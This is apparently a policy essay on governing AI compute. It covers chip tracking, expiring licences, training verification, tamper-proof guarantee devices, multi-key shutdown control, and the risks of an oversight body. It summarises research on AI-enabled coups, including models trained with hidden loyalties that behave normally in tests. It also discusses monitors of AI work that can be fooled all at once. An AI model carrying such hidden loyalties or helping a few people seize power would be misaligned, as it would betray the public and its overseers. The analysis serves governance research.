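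The complaint about trust is stronger. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could be back doors, which Nvidia denies. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies on behalf of the bill's supporters that the text explicitly forbids kill switches, but the July 2025 draft only states that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require one. The Act would not stop a Secretary who found the power to do so in another law, and the Anthropic letter of June 2026 shows how far a Secretary may stretch an old power. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also notes that the draft postpones measures such as slowing chips down until after a feasibility study, so Congress could return to them.

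An overseer also needs to know who is using a chip, not just where it is. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips and had the Chinese firm Alibaba as its anchor customer. Investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China, which a location check might have caught. But the check would have passed any chip that stayed in Southeast Asia while Alibaba used it over the internet. McGuire also sees the case as a warning against leaving enforcement to the companies that sell the chips, which is roughly how Fleet Intelligence works now.

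### Licences that expire

An expiring licence lets a chip run only for as long as somebody keeps renewing its permission. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, and each block controls some circuitry that the chip can't work without. The steps are as follows:

1. The block holds an allowance, which falls as the chip computes.
2. Before it runs out, the block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
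3. The authority signs the number and returns it as a new licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the silicon and refills the allowance. Because the number is new each time, an owner can't reuse an old licence.
5. If no valid licence arrives, the block introduces faults and the chip stops working properly.

The controls would need 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. A smuggled chip would then fail without inspectors having to find it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Pause Button", compares such controls to payroll tax, which the state collects before the worker is paid.

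The length of the licence determines whether it prevents a violation or only limits the damage. A site with 100,000 H100s can complete 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI agreement's limit, in under three hours, so its licences would need renewing more often than that to stop a forbidden run before it reached the limit. With monthly licences, the 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 could together perform up to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 360 times the limit, before they stopped.

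A gentler version, which Ansari takes from a report by the think tank RAND, would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. This would make the chip useless to most buyers. But 140,000 of them at 1% would still equal 1,400 H100s at full speed, enough to reach the MIRI limit in a little over eight days. To constrain a government with a large stock of chips, unlicensed chips would have to run much slower than that.

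Officials would still decide who gets a renewal, and software could refuse one automatically if a chip failed its location check. Foster originally told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it can connect.

### Checking what chips have computed

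Power meters are the least intrusive way to check on a working site. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips could have done, then compare the estimate with the total the owner declared. If a site drew enough power for 10,000 busy chips and the declared work needed only 7,000, the owner would have to explain the difference.

If the estimate is off by 2% at a site with 100,000 H100s, the work of 2,000 chips could go undetected, which is enough to finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about six days. An owner could also exaggerate what a job needed and use the spare chips for something else. Ansari found no published figures on how often power readings wrongly suggest training.

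Network taps, which Plan A would also use, give a more detailed picture. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering separate queries exchange much less, so a tap on the cables between them can distinguish training from answering queries. Engineers can add taps to existing hardware, which helps because most chips already in use lack strong security features. But the same cables can carry a company's model weights, so no company, let alone a rival government, would accept the device unless both sides had vetted it and the data went only to a sealed computer that reported discrepancies.

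Such a computer could also re-run samples of the work. The owner first hands over hashes of its records, so that inspectors could detect any later change. Inspectors then choose segments at random, and the owner sends the data for them to a small trusted cluster that both sides guard. The cluster repeats the calculation and reports whether the results match. If the owner faked 1% of a run's 100,000 segments, re-running 300 would expose at least one fake about 95% of the time.

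Those 300 segments are 0.3% of the run. For a run at the MIRI limit, sixteen H100s could check them in a little over two days. Checking a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about five weeks. A handful of technicians could therefore do work that would otherwise take many auditors, as long as the method is reliable. But chips don't always perform the steps of a calculation in the same order, so an honest re-run can give slightly different numbers. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat may be able to hide something within that tolerance.

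A cryptographic proof of training goes further by tying a finished model to its training history. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer saves snapshots of the weights during training, along with a record of the data used between them. A verifier can then pick two neighbouring snapshots and check that training on the recorded data leads from one to the other. If the snapshots pass these checks, the developer probably trained the model as declared, without adding forbidden data or extra compute.

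Ideally the verifier would see none of this. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* judged such proofs too inefficient for training runs and suggested a neutral cluster instead. Another option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even its owner can't look into, which can certify what code it ran. Nvidia's H100 has one, but according to Ansari it doesn't work across many chips, and frontier training runs use thousands.

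None of these proofs covers work the owner never declared, so the power meters or taps have to show that the declared jobs account for all the chips, and the search for hidden clusters has to continue. A proof that training used less than 10²⁴ FLOP also doesn't show that the resulting model is safe. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules that would reduce the danger as a separate problem.

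### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would combine most of these functions in one device. Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving. The guarantee processor could count operations, record which data a model trained on, and block work that broke a rule. It could also help show that something did not happen, such as undeclared training at a site, by accounting for everything the chips did. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

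The overseer would then learn only whether the agreed rules were followed. This is the most private of the options, but everyone would have to trust the device. Petrie and colleagues suggest building it from published designs that experts from any country could examine. They are confident that some version is feasible, though early versions may be less secure, and strong physical protection could take several years to develop.

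Inspectors would need to confirm that the finished devices matched the published design and that nobody had altered them since. A state's laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but Ansari thinks doing it to thousands would be impractical. The greater danger is a back door added at the factory, which would affect every chip made there. A few hundred inspectors at factories might therefore matter more than thousands at data centres. A random sample of about 300 chips would probably reveal that 1,000 out of 100,000 had been altered, just as it would if they were missing. If examining the chips destroyed them, the sample would cost roughly $9 million at H100 prices.

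Ansari cites an estimate that new hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If work had begun in 2026, wide use would come between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough to impose such designs until between about 2032 and 2036, so there is little room for delay.

Rapid growth in chip production would help. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, hardware from before the change would make up only about 1% of the total after four years. But those tens of millions of old chips would still need taps, sensors or human inspectors for as long as they worked.

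### Three keys out of five

Hardware that can switch off chips raises the question of who gives the command. Multi-party key control requires several independent key-holders to approve it. Baker and colleagues recommend something like this for any verification tool that can also enforce rules. For example, five organisations could each hold a key, and shutting down the registered chips could require at least three of them.

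The basic method splits a secret key among several holders so that any three can work it out, but any two know nothing about it. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the graph's vertical axis, and each holder has one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola whose own axis is vertical, but infinitely many such parabolas pass through any two. Better systems let three holders sign a command jointly without assembling the key, because anyone who saw the whole key could later use it alone.

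Let p be the chance that a holder approves a wrongful shutdown, and q the chance that a holder fails to approve a rightful one. With n holders, of whom k must approve, the chance that a wrongful shutdown goes through is

W = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

and the chance that a rightful one fails is

B = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − q)ⁱ × qⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. Take p as 10%, because a holder might be corrupt or deceived, and q as 20%, because a holder might be slow, unconvinced or protective of its own industry. Both numbers are illustrative. Three particular holders approve a wrongful request, and the other two refuse, with probability 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%. There are ways to pick the three, ten in all, which makes 0.81%. Adding the cases where four or five approve gives 0.86%.

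| Approvals required, out of five | Wrongful shutdown goes through | Rightful shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring four keys instead of three makes a wrongful shutdown about 19 times less likely, but makes a rightful one four or five times more likely to fail. Two or three keys look better than four if a mistaken shutdown would mean losing a few days' business and a missed one could cause irreversible harm. The case for four is stronger if somebody might use the switch to cripple a rival.

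These figures assume that the holders decide independently, and they probably wouldn't. The same false intelligence could convince all five, or one software flaw could expose all their keys. A 2% chance of such a common failure would raise the risk of a wrongful shutdown from 0.86% to 2.8% if three keys were required, and even requiring all five would leave it at 2%. Adding holders helps only if they have different sources of information, different equipment and different interests.

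The figures are also for a single attempt. If someone made a wrongful request every month and the holders judged each one independently, the chance that at least one succeeded within ten years would be about 64%. A refused request should therefore have consequences for whoever made it.

With expiring licences, chips stop when the holders do nothing, so requiring more approvals makes a shutdown more likely. If three of five holders had to approve each monthly renewal, and each failed to do so 20% of the time, renewal would fail 5.8% of the time, and legitimate data centres would shut down about once every 17 months. Requiring all five is the safest rule against a wrongful shutdown command, but it would be the worst rule for renewals, because any one holder could stop every chip by not responding. Ansari rates multi-party control as speculative, with no prototype, and lists what to do about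 an unresponsive holder among the open questions.

### AI systems as monitors

AI systems could take over much of the reading and checking that remains. Ansari cites a proposal for AI systems to evaluate models, write transparency reports and detect safety incidents. Simpler software can already tell AI training from other work by its use of power, network and processors, and has reached 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to fool it.

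Software that is 95% accurate still produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose cloud companies run a million large jobs a month, 100 of them forbidden, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 forbidden jobs and about 50,000 innocent ones. At an hour per flag, the reviews would take about 375 people working 1,600 hours a year. Reviewing every job without the software would take 7,500 people.

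A more capable AI could then review the flags. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms but also 10% of the flags on real violations, about 585 flags a month would remain, which four or five people could handle. The body would cut its review staff by almost 99%, but it would miss 14 or 15 of every 100 violations instead of five. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one missed run could do, and for a rule that must never be broken, it probably isn't.

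AI monitors also tend to fail together. Copies of one model would all make the same mistake, so a trick that worked once would work at all 1,000 data centres, whereas human inspectors make different mistakes at different sites. Plan A proposes using monitors from several companies and countries, which would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may share blind spots.

AI monitors could protect privacy better than human inspectors do. A model in a sealed environment could read a company's records, report only whether it found a violation, and keep no copy. But a small change to the instructions that define a violation could turn a search for bioweapons into a search for political opponents without anyone outside noticing. Publishing a hash of the current instructions would at least reveal that they had changed, and outside auditors could then ask to see the change.

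### Fewer people in charge of more chips

Location checks, power meters and re-run samples only provide information. They would let an oversight body cover more with fewer staff, but it would still need courts, police or a willing owner to stop a violation. Expiring licences, off-switches and guarantee processors add coercive capacity because they stop chips directly. A government could adopt the information tools alone, as the Chip Security Act roughly does.

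Treaty members who feared a run of a few hours would probably want both, and the body would then be small and very powerful. Epoch AI has counted 20 million frontier chips. A permanent post at each of 1,000 sites takes about 5,000 people, or one for every 4,000 chips. If automation cut the staff to 300, there would be one for every 67,000 chips. If three key-holders could shut down all 20 million, there would be one for every seven million or so.

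If inspectors had to switch off the chips by hand, an official who wanted to shut down a company for bad reasons would need hundreds of people to carry out the order. Any of them could refuse, ask for a warrant or call a newspaper. If the chips were controlled by keys, the official would need only three approvals, or a way to seize the keys. Hundreds of technicians might still maintain the system, but none of them would have to help carry out the order.

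## How an oversight body can become a danger

Many public agencies have done lasting harm without intending to, by outgrowing their original purpose, coming to share the interests of the companies they supervised, or finding new uses for records they already held. Deliberate misuse of a compute off-switch would require a motive and a plan. With advanced AI, a handful of officials might also be able to take over a government with very little help.

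### Growth of mandate and budget

The best-known theory of why agencies grow comes from the economist William Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He assumed that officials try to maximise their agency's total budget, because pay, reputation, power and patronage all tend to rise with it. In his model, the agency offers the legislature a set amount of work for a lump sum, take it or leave it. The legislature knows what the work is worth to it, but not how cheaply the agency could do it.

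Niskanen's worked example fits an inspectorate fairly well. Suppose that the first inspection is worth 200 to the public, that each further one is worth 1 less, and that Q inspections cost 75 + 0.25Q each. A competitive market would supply 100 inspections, which would cost 10,000 and be worth 15,000. A budget-maximising agency would keep adding inspections until their total cost had used up their total worth:

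200Q − Q²/2 = 75Q + Q²/4

In the model's solution, the agency would carry out about 167 inspections on a budget of 19,444. The public would pay nearly twice as much and get no net benefit. The last inspection would cost 158 and be worth only 33. An auditor would find no waste, because the agency would do every inspection as cheaply as it could.

The model also gives reason to doubt that automation would shrink an agency. If better equipment cut the starting cost in the example from 75 to 50, the agency would make 200 inspections and its budget would rise slightly, to 20,000. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) similarly argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at most mental work, makes monitoring cheaper, governments will watch more things and punish minor breaches that officials used to overlook.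 In 2022, for example, American road-safety regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. A chip regulator with automatic meters could likewise fine every owner whose register was an hour late.

An agency's reach can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and that limit has never risen with prices. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, calculated that an inflation-adjusted limit would have been about $73,000 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. Banks filed about 20.8 million reports that year. The Treasury bureau that collects them has about 300 employees, or roughly one for every 70,000 reports. A compute threshold fixed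 in FLOP would extend an agency's reach in much the same way, because more developers pass it each year.

The DEA's budget has also grown, from about $75 million when it began in 1973 to about $3 billion a year now, a nearly sixfold increase after inflation. This fits Niskanen's theory, but a growing drug trade and a Congress that wanted more arrests could also explain it.

The theory that agencies maximize their budgets has done poorly in tests. Thomas McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, ran the first direct tests and found that existing research on government activity supported neither of the two sets of predictions he derived from the model. Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, calls the empirical record mixed and notes that any test has to assume something about how closely the legislature supervises the agency. The inspectorates most like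 a compute body seem under-resourced. The IAEA and the OPCW are both short of money, and the NRC has lost more than a quarter of the nearly 4,000 staff it had around 2010.

In Niskanen's 1975 revision of the theory, as Weimer describes it, officials also cared about the money left over after doing the work at the lowest cost, which they could spend on making their own jobs easier. In 1991 Niskanen accepted that some officials are zealots for whatever their agency produces. Zealots seem the more likely problem in a body that exists to prevent human extinction. Its staff might accept modest pay but press for lower thresholds and wider access, and they would control much of the secret evidence about whether the danger justified these demands.

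### Capture by the regulated companies

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry has a lot to gain from rules that keep out rivals, and its few members can easily organise to get them. The cost falls on millions of customers, each of whom loses too little to fight back. If a rule took $10 a year from each of 100 million people and gave the money to five companies, each company would gain $200 million a year, enough to hire many lobbyists.

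One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had to approve any new airline flying between American states. From its creation in 1938 until the late 1970s, it let no new company into the main long-distance market. Airlines that flew only within California, outside the board's control, charged about half as much for similar distances.

Licensing could shield the leading AI companies in the same way. If tests, audits and lawyers for a licence cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. Delays would also hurt the start-up more, because the established company could sell its existing models while it waited. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended to a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government license AI above a certain level of capability, critics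 suspected him of trying to protect OpenAI from competition.

How much a licence protects established companies from competition depends on its compute threshold. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million, so a licence requirement at that level would not affect a university laboratory or an ordinary start-up. At the MIRI agreement's lower limit, almost every newcomer would need approval.

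AI companies have not always acted as if they expected to control their regulator. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's bill SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. Stigler's theory also has trouble explaining why Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 although most of them objected. But a company may oppose a strict law and still welcome a licensing office that it can influence.

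Capture through dependence is harder to rule out. A regulator would need engineers, models to test and computing power, and the leading companies have most of all three. After the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic promised to supply staff and compute for the government's work. Leicht argues that the US government and the leading companies increasingly depend on each other. The government needs the companies for its strategic lead and for the stock market, and the companies accept a good deal of control to keep competing. A regulator in that position could be harsh with a company over one model and still be unwilling to let the company fail.

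### Promoting an industry while regulating it

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme, including weapons. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both promoting the industry and judging whether its reactors were safe enough to license. The AEC also decided which nuclear information the public could see.

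Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used secrecy to protect the commission. In 1947 one of them told colleagues to keep secret any document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In 1957 the AEC published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s government scientists revised the study for the larger reactors that companies were then planning, and raised the estimate to as many as 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not release the revision until 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

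By then the commission had lost much of its credibility. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own scientists testified that they doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work as well as its rules assumed. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974. Licensing and inspection went to the new NRC, while weapons and research went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

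A government that built frontier AI itself while licensing everyone else's compute would have the same conflict of interest as the AEC. Its officials could refuse a rival's training run on safety grounds, approve their own, and classify the test results for both. Sastry and colleagues include a joint AI megaproject among the options that compute policy could support, though they do not recommend it. The US Commerce Department already has a milder conflict, because it both promotes American AI exports and restricts them through BIS. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would take 25% of the proceeds when Nvidia sold H200 chips to China. That gives the government a financial interest in sales that BIS has to approve or refuse.

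Separating promotion from regulation helps less than one might hope. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay. The IAEA has promoted civilian nuclear power since 1957, yet it has still reported Iraq, North Korea and Iran for breaking their agreements. However, it doesn't run reactors or make weapons, so it rarely has to judge its own projects.

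### New uses for old records

A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 and found that they had often collected information for one purpose and used it for another. In 1945, for example, the Army persuaded three telegraph companies to hand over copies of international telegrams so that it could read foreign governments' messages. The National Security Agency later took over the programme and searched the telegrams for the names of Americans on watch lists, including civil rights and anti-war activists. Documents declassified in 2013 showed that Church had also been on a watch list. No court had approved the programme, which collected millions of telegrams before it ended in 1975.

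In the 1970s, the US Senate's Church Committee found that the FBI had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at its headquarters and had at one point kept a list of at least 26,000 people to detain in a national emergency. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a closer parallel for a compute regulator, because it holds records that the law compels people to supply. The committee found that between 1969 and 1973 the IRS kept intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups, and opened some tax investigations for political reasons.

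Congress responded by restricting the sharing of tax records in 1976 and, in 1978, requiring agencies to get warrants from a special court for national-security wiretaps inside the country. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials, and a federal judge blocked the arrangement that November, so the safeguards still have some force. But the telegram programme ran for thirty years before anyone stopped it, and the IRS handed over tens of thousands of addresses before the judge ruled.

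A chip register would reveal much less about a person than a tax return does. It would show officials which companies and universities own large clusters, and most of that is no secret. Records of what the chips are doing would be far more sensitive, especially if inspectors could read people's conversations with AI systems, as critics fear they could under Plan A. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power. They also think better lie detectors, which would make interviews with AI companies' staff more useful, could be abused.

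### Seizure from within

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster danger in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). Anyone who has seized a state has needed many helpers, including soldiers, police and the officials who keep the country running, and any of them could refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would no longer need most of those people. The danger comes from AI obeying a few people, so it could arise without AI turning against humans.

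Davidson and colleagues think a small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him or her personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into its models, which would behave normally in tests and act on the loyalty later, perhaps once the military depended on them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was better than human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

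The failure of martial law in South Korea in 2024 shows how much the reluctance of subordinates can matter. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December and sent troops to the National Assembly, but enough lawmakers got in to vote against the declaration within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office the following April, credited this partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems under Yoon's control might have carried out the same orders without reluctance.

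A small staff is therefore no safeguard. Suppose a wrongful order needs n people to cooperate and each refuses with probability r, independently of the others. The order succeeds with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ

If each person had only a 2% chance of refusing, an order that needed 300 people to comply would succeed about 0.2% of the time, while one that needed three would succeed 94% of the time. To give as much protection as the 300, each of the three would need about an 87% chance of refusing.

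A large staff is only a moderate protection against abuse, because officials do not decide independently of one another and a leader can choose obedient ones. The telegram programme lasted thirty years although it needed the cooperation of an intelligence agency and three companies. A large staff does make exposure more likely. The reporter Seymour Hersh learned of the CIA's domestic spying from sources inside the government, and his articles in late 1974 helped bring about the Church Committee.

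Automation would weaken two protections against abuse of power, the need for many people's cooperation and officials' fear of punishment. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI could let an ever smaller group watch and control a population without millions of willing officials. Bullock and colleagues expect very few people to end up making the decisions if AI takes over officials' work and nobody deliberately decentralises control. They add that a government cannot punish an AI official as it can a human one. A human who obeys an illegal order has to worry about a future trial.

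An oversight body for compute would be an attractive target for anyone trying to seize power. Whoever controlled it could switch off other people's AI systems while keeping their own running, and would already have monitoring equipment in every large data centre. Leicht thinks such control could last, because a government that held the chips and the software could use the most advanced AI to watch its competitors and keep them from catching up.

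Whoever controlled an off-switch for chips would still need soldiers and police to seize power, at least until machines could replace them. An honest oversight body could also be one of the better defences against a coup by the head of an AI company, since its inspectors could look for hidden loyalties in models and notice a secret training run. Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits, but the audits would protect the public much less if the government could exempt its own AI systems.

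### One target for thieves, saboteurs and mistakes

An oversight body can do harm even when everyone in it is honest. Sastry and colleagues warn that kill switches could let outsiders take control of the hardware, and that central records of chip use would attract criminals and spies.

Telephone companies have already had this problem with police wiretapping equipment. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials said that Chinese hackers had broken into several US phone companies and reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The companies had built this access for legitimate investigators, so the hackers did not have to build their own.

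An oversight body could also do widespread damage by mistake. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand, and airlines and hospitals had trouble for days. A faulty licence update could stop most of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips in the same way. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 an hour for each chip, the lost computing alone would cost $1.2 billion a day. The damage to hospitals, banks and power companies that had come to depend on AI would probably be much greater.

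Some of this risk exists already, because so few companies make and run AI chips. A flawed or malicious software update from Nvidia could affect millions of them. In 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a private company with no official oversight role, crashed millions of computers. An off-switch would add another weak point, but without one, the world would be unable to stop a model that was spreading through data centres on its own. Splitting the keys to the switch among several holders makes theft harder, but does not protect against a software error that every holder approves in good faith.

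### The dangers of having no oversight body

Each of these dangers has a counterpart without an oversight body. A few companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and voters can neither elect nor remove the people who run them. A company can grow, misuse its customers' records or fail at a critical moment as easily as an agency can. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the possibility that human-level AI could radically concentrate the global economy and break democratic and egalitarian institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and also thinks AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

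Presidents can also gain power over AI without an agency, as the June 2026 shutdown showed. Critics who reject a regulator because a politician might abuse it have to explain why it is better for the government to act through private letters.

The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that people often reject a flawed real arrangement because it falls short of an ideal one, when they should compare it with the other real arrangements available. Niskanen's 1968 example compares two such arrangements. When 100 inspections would be best, a private monopoly supplies 50 and an agency supplies 167. The monopoly produces about 75% of the possible net benefit and the agency about 56%, and all of the agency's net benefit goes to its suppliers. Niskanen concluded that replacing a monopoly with an agency solved nothing. His conclusion is less persuasive for AI safety, because most of the people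 whom a catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers, so unregulated companies would probably supply even less safety than the monopolist in the example.

The argument over Plan A is partly about which alternative to compare it with. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote that the team had tried hard to reduce concentration of power, and that Anthropic's and OpenAI's current plans concentrate it at least as much, in the name of a greater good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that the plan has real costs but objects to people who equate such controls with authoritarian rule, and invites them to propose something better. The critic on LessWrong reasonably asks for the same realism about governments. An intergovernmental body might not have better incentives than competing companies, and people who dislike the companies' incentives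 are often tempted to imagine such a body as a single, sensible actor.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What restrains them | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special oversight | Heads of a few AI and cloud companies | Competition, ordinary law, their own staff | Companies race past warnings, or one of them gains lasting dominance |
| Informal control by the executive | A president and a few appointees | Courts, often too late; questions from legislators | Favouritism and arbitrary shutdowns |
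| Regulator created by law | Officials with defined powers | Courts, legislature, budget | Capture, or slow growth of its reach |
| Pact between the United States and China | Two governments | Each other | Deadlock, or an agreement that serves both governments at their citizens' expense |

Bullock and colleagues describe the dangers of too little and too much state power using an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between two kinds of state. An "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, while a "despotic Leviathan" is strong enough to suppress the society it governs. Countries stay in the corridor only if the state and society keep growing stronger together, and a new technology can upset the balance.

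AGI could make a state too strong or too weak. It could give the state cheap surveillance and AI officials who never refuse an order. If private groups adopted it faster than the state did, it could help them hide money in complicated financial structures, invent false identities and act too fast for the authorities to follow. An oversight body that watched only a thousand large data centres would mainly strengthen the state against a few very powerful companies, while one that read everybody's conversations with AI would strengthen it against the whole population.

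It helps to write the comparison down. Let a be the amount by which an oversight body lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, b the amount by which it raises the probability of lasting despotism, and C and D how bad each of these would be. Leaving aside its ordinary costs, the body is worth having if

a × C > b × D

b is a net figure, the risk the body adds minus the risk it removes, and both sides of the public argument tend to get it wrong for that reason. Suppose a body had a 2% chance of becoming despotic, but cut the chance that a president or the head of an AI company seized power from 3% to 2%. Then b would be about 1%. If the body cut that chance to zero, b would be negative, and even people who cared only about liberty would want the body. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

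The danger depends largely on whether the body would replace powers that officials already use informally or add to them. If Congress created a compute regulator and also stopped the Commerce Secretary from shutting down models by private letter, fewer people might be able to act on their own judgement. If the Secretary kept that power, a president would have two ways to switch off a rival's AI.

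## Rules that keep the body small and accountable

Legislators can limit an oversight body's power before it begins work. Other agencies have tried most of the useful limits, so there is some record of what each one prevents. Each limit also has a drawback, usually that the body catches fewer violations or catches them later.

### Limits in the mandate

The simplest way to keep an oversight body from expanding its reach is to set a threshold that its officials cannot lower on their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention has done this since 1997. A company must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a war gas also used to make plastics, and inspectors from the OPCW, the treaty's oversight body, may routinely visit only plants that make more than 200 tonnes.

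A compute threshold is harder to fix in law because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If legislators vote on the threshold once a year and that compute falls threefold between votes, they could allow for the fall by setting the threshold at a third of the level that worries them. At the fastest estimate, a sixtyfold fall, they would have to set it at a sixtieth, which would cover far more owners.

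Officials rarely need emergency powers to keep up with ordinary progress. The compute needed would fall by about 9% at the slow rate and 29% at the fast one over the 30 days for which the MIRI agreement's Director-General may change a threshold alone. A sudden discovery is a better reason for these powers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at the slow rate.

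Coarse rules also keep a body small. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested making AI companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. Inspectors could check the split without reading anyone's code or conversations. Kokotajlo guesses that companies now use about half their compute for research and training, and that the rule might slow progress by 25–50%. But if a company's compute tripled every year, its research and training compute would pass its current level again after about ten months, so the rule would also need to cap growth to keep its effect.

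An expiry date guards against a power outlasting the reason for it. Congress put one on the law that the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the June 2015 deadline forced a vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Most such votes renew the power instead. Congress renewed a larger one, to collect foreigners' messages from American companies, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Expiry dates mostly give critics a regular chance to demand changes.

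Renewal votes can also end a useful body by accident. If each vote had a 90% chance of passing, a body that needed one every two years would have a 59% chance of surviving its first ten years. With a vote every five years, the chance would be 81%. Arms control agreements already break down often. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

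It would be safer to let only the strongest powers expire, such as emergency shutdowns and surprise entry, and to keep the chip register and routine inspections permanent. One vote can restore a lapsed power, but a register that nobody has updated for two years may take far longer to repair. The MIRI agreement has no expiry date, but its members would meet every three years to review it.

### Dividing the work

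The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest is a good reason to keep people who build AI from licensing it. Investigating and judging should be separated for the same reason. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally bars an official who investigates or prosecutes a case from helping to decide it. Air safety goes further by giving investigations to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which cannot regulate airlines. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the regulators. Although it can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations, other organisations adopt about four in five of them. Its investigations often take a year or more, which is acceptable for learning from past accidents but too slow for preventing an imminent one.

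Engineers can build a similar division into monitoring equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which one set of devices records what the chips do and a separate, isolated system evaluates the records. Someone who corrupted the evaluation system could produce a false result but could not alter the records, so someone else could still check them.

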